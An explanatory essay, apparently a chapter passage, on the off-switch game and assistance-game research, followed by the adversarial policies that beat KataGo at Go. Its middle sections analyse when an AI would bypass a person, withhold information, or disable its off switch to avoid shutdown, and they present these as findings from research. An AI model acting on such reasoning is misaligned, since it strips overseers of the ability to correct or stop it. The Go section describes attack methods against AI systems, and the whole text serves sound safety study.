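After MacKay's talk, a listener named Major Hume asked about a scientist who calculates that a certain man, if told he will choose porridge, will choose prunes out of "cussedness". The scientist tells the man "porridge" and writes "prunes" in his own notes. MacKay replied that the note would lose its validity if the scientist showed it to the man. That is true, but the man hasn't seen the note, and it correctly predicts what he will eat.

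A person's determination to be contrary doesn't help her defy a prediction she can neither see nor reconstruct, because a good forecaster takes that determination into account.

A person who has made a decision that the forecaster doesn't know about may still have an ordinary information edge. If she is certain to resign tomorrow, she knows that any forecast below 100% is too low, even without seeing it. The value of this edge depends on how reliably she does what she intends, and people often overestimate that. In the charity flower sale that Epley and Dunning studied, at least 40% of the students said they would buy a flower and then didn't, so at most 60% were right about themselves. An observer who asked them nothing and predicted that nobody would buy one would have been right about 57% of them.

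The Psychologist (2014) describes similar results when researchers asked people whether they would give to charity, vote or cooperate with a stranger in an experiment. Respondents consistently said they were much more likely than their peers to do these things. But like the students at the flower sale, they predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

One plausible explanation is that people rely on their good intentions when they think about themselves, and on what usually happens when they think about others. A student who says she will buy a flower may be expressing an intention in Anscombe's sense, without asking herself how often she carries out such intentions. A forecaster who has her answer can check how many people who said the same thing at earlier sales then bought one.

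## A machine that defers because people know their own preferences

A machine built to satisfy a person's preferences, without knowing exactly what they are, has a reason to let her stop it. If she reaches for the off switch, she probably knows something about her preferences that the machine does not. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed designing AI systems around this idea. In their model, called an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them.

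The proposal responds to a worry that machines with fixed goals may resist being switched off. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. She knows U, while the robot knows only how probable each value of U is.

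If she never errs, she lets the robot act exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot would choose the better of acting, worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off. The gain from waiting is therefore

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's choice reveals the sign of U before the robot acts, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

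Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to U being +10 and a 40% chance to U being −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action if U is −10. She knows whether the robot's estimate of 2 is 8 too low or 12 too high, and the robot benefits from that knowledge by leaving the decision to her, even though it can't tell which is true.

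The argument works only if her choice depends on U. If lightning had a 40% chance of switching the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the value of acting.

The person a machine defers to needs to recognise whether a particular action is good for her. She doesn't have to be able to describe her preferences, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't. But she has to foresee what the action will do and how she will feel about it, and people are worse at this than at reporting how they feel now.

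### When she makes mistakes

Suppose she now makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U, and let p be the robot's probability that U is +10. The two options are worth

waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Acting is better than waiting when 2p − 1 exceeds p − e, that is, when p exceeds 1 − e. Switching off is better than waiting when p is below e. If she errs 10% of the time, the robot therefore waits only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

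| Robot's probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | −0.5 | Switch itself off (0) |
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Act or wait |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

If the action has a 95% chance of being good, there is a 9.5% chance that it is good and she stops it by mistake, but only a 4.5% chance that it is bad and she rightly stops it. If she presses the switch, she is probably wrong, so the robot serves her better by bypassing her.

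The threshold of 1 − e applies only when the possible gain and loss are equal. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the robot would wait until it was about 99.9% confident. Even someone who often makes mistakes is worth consulting when the action could do great harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

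gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how strongly, on average, her willingness to let the robot act rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what to do, and the toddler's choices would carry little information, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

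Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions other assumptions. An AI might not value learning, because the result about free information holds for agents that maximise expected utility, and an agent with a different decision rule may prefer not to know. Neth adds that an AI that does value learning might still not learn our actual preferences.

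### When the robot also has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but a capable robot will often have seen things that she has not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They found that the robot may then have a reason to bypass the person even if she always reasons well.

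In the main example, an AI has code that is supposed to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
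| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, she can't infer the code's type from being asked. On version 1.0 the average value of running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The average result over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

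If the AI could tell her the code's type, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. In general, if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. In the original off-switch game, the person knows more. If the AI instead knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer.

When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, she at first knows only the first digit of her version number, and the AI asks her about both types of code. Once she knows the full number, the AI asks about only one type and runs the other without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which letting the AI send her a limited message makes it defer less.

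The AI's lower deference in these examples benefits her, at least by the game's payoffs, but it becomes a problem if those payoffs leave out something she cares about. If she ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies, more information can also lead her to worse decisions, so the AI could have a reason to withhold information from her. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur outside constructed examples.

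A person may also fail to intervene when the robot knows that she should. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see from the floor. Taking the item is worth −840 to her with the damaged bracket and would be worth +430 with a sound one. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she puts the average value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

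The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking loses them 100. If she would approve anyway, asking gains nothing, so the robot goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack. If she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and they would lose 100 instead of 840. The robot has the inside information here, and its question warns her only if she knows how to interpret it. Tong's analysis of repeated rounds suggests she could learn this from experience.

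### What the robot learns from her choices

Each choice the person makes reveals something about her preferences to the robot, just as an insider's order reveals part of her secret to the market. Suppose the same action comes up repeatedly, always with the same U, and she errs independently 10% of the time. The robot starts with a 60% probability that the action is good. She is nine times as likely to approve a good action as a bad one, so a single approval raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 93%, which is above the 90% threshold. A robot that considered only the next decision would stop asking after one approval, but one that planned ahead might ask for longer because her answers would help with later decisions.

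In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of her orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. If she does err, a fully obedient robot does worse because it carries out her mistakes. In their simulations, the learning robot did better than an obedient one but followed fewer and fewer orders, until it obeyed only when the order was the best choice. A more erratic person eventually gains more from a disobedient robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence.

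These results assume that the robot can represent what its owner cares about, but Milli and colleagues also tested robots that could not. When a robot's model of its owner's preferences included irrelevant features, it obeyed somewhat too often but still did better than a completely obedient robot. When the model left out features that mattered, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the completely obedient robot. For example, a delivery robot's model might cover only speed and cost. If its owner orders a slow, expensive route because it is quiet, no preference about speed and cost could explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake.

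To guard against this, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot first obey several orders, ten in their simulation, and check whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot should keep obeying.

### A robot with the wrong objective

A small programming error can completely remove a robot's reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or +54.

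A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she orders, because both values it considers possible are higher than 1. In 5% of cases the error is present and the true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so on average she would be better off without the robot. Letting her order a shutdown partway through doesn't help. The robot takes her order as evidence, but continuing would still be right under either value it considers possible.

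If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because a robot without the error would then shut down too.

Carey also shows that the check for a wrong model can fail. Suppose a robot records shutting down and continuing as the same action. It would seem to predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, and could then ignore every order to shut down. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that overrides the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

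### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, that an AI can learn what the person knows and then have no further reason to defer to her. If it expects this, it may have a reason to resist being switched off now.

In the example there, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is right. It is pursuing the first when its programmers move to switch it off, so it infers that one of the other two must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 3 on whichever is right, and people left to themselves would score 6. If these are its only options, the AI should shut down. But if it could avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which function was right and then pursue that one, it might score 9.

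Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game, the robot learns about U only from the person's choice. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) includes among its conditions for deference that the robot has no other sources, that its uncertainty is calibrated and that the person is sufficiently rational.

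Designers can't easily avoid the problem by giving the AI uncertainty it cannot resolve. The AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right utility function, and then it can learn that function by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour is unrelated to the right function, it has no reason to defer and will maximise the average of the functions it considers possible.

This would be harmless if the AI ended up with the right preferences, but Arbital assumes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People have inside information about the colour, so the AI has a reason to consult them until it knows the answer. The most important thing they know is that they don't want the paperclips, but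 the AI is not uncertain about whether to make them, so this knowledge has no bearing on its objective.

Arbital also appeals to epistemic efficiency. If we can predict that the AI will eventually want to run things without us, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict it too, and will act accordingly from the start. This seems right if our prediction relies only on things the AI can also observe, such as its own design. The AI may not even need superhuman reasoning to make the same prediction.

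### Can the uncertainty last?

Defenders of assistance games can accept that deference will end, because an AI that has correctly learned what people want would no longer need an off switch. Ending deference is safe only if the right preferences are among the possibilities the AI considers from the start, and if it interprets people's behaviour well enough to find them. Carey doubts that designers can achieve this, because considering every possible set of values is computationally intractable and any shortcut may contain errors. Researchers have made progress on the computing problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system, Assistance Zero, that gave effective help in the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But the possible goals in Minecraft are much easier to specify than everything people might value.

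The AI might also never finish learning, because people may keep acquiring private information as their preferences change and they face new situations. This would preserve deference only if the AI could not get the same information more easily in another way, and if people's errors stayed small compared with its remaining uncertainty. Even then, the AI might have a reason to keep asking people questions without having one to keep the off switch working.

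Designers could also make the AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives a robot a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Designers would have to accept the lost usefulness, and the AI would have to be unaware that it is too uncertain or have no reason to correct this.

A request to shut down may matter for reasons beyond the information it provides. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an order and trying to avoid it. In the earlier example, a robot that is 95% confident gains only 0.5 by bypassing the person. If her dislike of being bypassed outweighs that gain, the robot should wait. This works only if the AI has learned that she dislikes being bypassed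 and gives that dislike enough weight even when it thinks it could gain much more by disobeying.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI needs incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. An agent with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so an AI could in principle put obeying a shutdown order above any other gain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends Garber and colleagues' game to many steps and defines an acceptable AI partly as one that never disables, hides or presses its own off switch. Christiano has proposed that rewarding deference in training could make an AI reliably willing to accept correction.

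Developers would have to make such a rule or disposition hold in situations they had not anticipated. But if they succeeded, a person could still switch the AI off after it had learned everything she knew about her own preferences.

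## People who beat a superhuman Go program

A machine that defers to a person about her preferences does so because she knows something it doesn't. Players of the board game Go have no such private information, because both see every stone and nothing depends on chance. Even so, a good amateur can beat the best public Go program almost every time. The program usually plays far better than any person, but it badly misjudges one kind of position, and people can predict that error.

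Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to control more of the board than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

### How strong KataGo is

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Its developers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the version it studied plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits. At 512 visits, it estimates KataGo's rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time, which means KataGo would win about 98% of games between them.

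The researchers estimated these ratings indirectly, from matches between programs. But their attack also works against KataGo at 10 million visits, so it hardly matters if the threshold for superhuman play is somewhat higher than 128 visits.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program, the adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

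The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass when it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, then trained another adversary. This one played about a million games, used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and found a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

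| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it earned a beginner's rank on the Go website KGS. It wins only by exploiting a particular fault in KataGo.

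### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring easily, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' online commentary, describes one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. The adversary began building the small group at move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

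KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. In one game the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then returned to about 99% twice before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

The researchers confirmed that the ring shape matters by changing the colour of one stone to break the ring. In one position from a real game, this changed the score by at most a point and did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

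David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups that form a ring. Such rings are rare in normal play. Self-play may also fail to correct the error because both sides share it, so neither exploits it.

### What Kellin Pelrine could predict

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then used its method without computer help during play. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

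His opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot then available on KGS, according to the researchers' page *Human games*. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He even beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top player to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo itself at 100,000 visits.

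Pelrine could recognise and create one type of position, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group and enemy stones close in from outside. He knew that KataGo would overestimate its chances there, probably until it could no longer save the ring. In his game at 100,000 visits, he had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo did not resign until move 210. He could not have predicted each of KataGo's moves, and KataGo evaluated ordinary positions far better than he did.

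KataGo is superhuman but not epistemically efficient relative to Pelrine, since he could predict the direction of some of its errors. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so a typical mid-game estimate of 99% was about 96 percentage points too high. Some of this error arose because KataGo could still have won with the right moves, and the estimate didn't account for its later mistakes. Once the ring could not be saved, the estimate was wrong even if KataGo played correctly from then on.

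*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over, would consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can find the saving move virtually every time. Someone who knows about the rings can also tell when to overrule KataGo, unlike many of the sales planners who overruled a forecast.

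### A reasoning edge found by experiment

The position on the board determines whether KataGo's side would win with best play by both players, so no further observation could improve a perfect reasoner's estimate of that outcome. Unlike company insiders, the people who beat KataGo therefore had no information advantage, and KataGo's error was entirely a failure of reasoning.

Pelrine had evidence that KataGo lacked, but it was about KataGo rather than the board. This evidence was hard to get. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the fault. A program found it by playing a million games against a copy of KataGo, and Pelrine could then learn it from the game records.

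Someone who wants to beat a program doesn't need a copy of that exact program. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Leela Zero was using about a tenth as much search as it had against the adversary, but Pelrine may also have done better because he understood the idea and could adapt it. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

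### Attempts to repair the fault

More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But a later adversary, trained against deeper search, set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from that adversary's games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

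In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings, and later added more. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting versions and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was causing the weakness.

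The table shows how often adversaries won before and after the researchers retrained them against each defence, with the defending program's visits in brackets.

| Program | Earlier adversary | Adversary retrained against this program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
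| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence worked against attacks the program had trained on, or in the transformer's case against one developed for a different network, but none withstood a new adversary. All the retrained adversaries in the table still used rings, which varied in size, position and inner shape in ways that matter little to a person defending against them. Another adversary found a weakness that did not involve a ring, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The adversary's win rate fell to zero after the developer added examples of this attack to the training.

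The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the nine-round version, which won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. The defences also weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, as the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines a KataGo-style design with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

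When an insider reveals her secret, a good reasoner can use it immediately. KataGo, however, trained on many examples of lost rings of stones and learned to handle those, but did not learn the general rule, which a beginner could learn from a short explanation.

### Would a more general agent repair itself?

One objection is that KataGo has this fault only because it is so narrow. It cannot read about its losses or experiment on a copy of itself. A superintelligence could do both, and might find and repair such a fault before any person knew about it.

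The researchers' experience is some evidence against this. They had general intelligence, knew exactly what was wrong, and could retrain the program, yet they did not fully remove the fault. A superintelligence that is itself a neural network might also be able to describe one of its faults but not remove it by training.

Tseng and colleagues tried only a few fairly simple defences, with limited resources. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, and that ways to find attacks with less computing power would help. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

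A general agent might not need to retrain its network, because it could write a separate program to check for rings. The researchers did something similar when they stopped the first adversary with a rule about passing. That adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But the rule created a new weakness by forcing KataGo to move in some positions where it should have passed, and another adversary learned to exploit this. A superintelligence would presumably write better rules and test them more thoroughly. The Go results show that a system with superhuman ability in a domain can still make simple errors, but they are only weak evidence that a general agent could not correct them.

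### An agent that keeps learning

Wang and colleagues assume that the program they attack does not change. Pelrine could use the same plan in 15 games because the bot did not change between games. A human champion who lost this way would probably become suspicious after a game or two. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while opponents are still looking for a weakness, but do not test any. An attacker who exploited a weakness in such a program would also reveal it.

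An agent can also keep learning without correcting a fault. One of the adversaries beat successive versions of KataGo over many months. The adversary's win rate fell sharply only after the developer added positions from its games to KataGo's training. Until then, ordinary self-play had apparently provided little training signal for correcting this error. People with an old copy of a learning agent might therefore find a fault that the current version still has.

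But the old copy may become a poor guide as the agent changes. After the researchers retrained their original adversary to beat the May 2023 version of KataGo, it won 56% of games against the 2022 version, down from 97%.

Go is also unusually easy to experiment on, because its rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and researchers can play a million games against a copy without consequences. An agent that acts in the world might behave differently if it recognised a test, and its owner might not let outsiders run a copy. But attackers in Go can only place a stone or pass. They have many more ways to look for a fault in an agent that reads documents and talks to people, which is partly why Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside Go.
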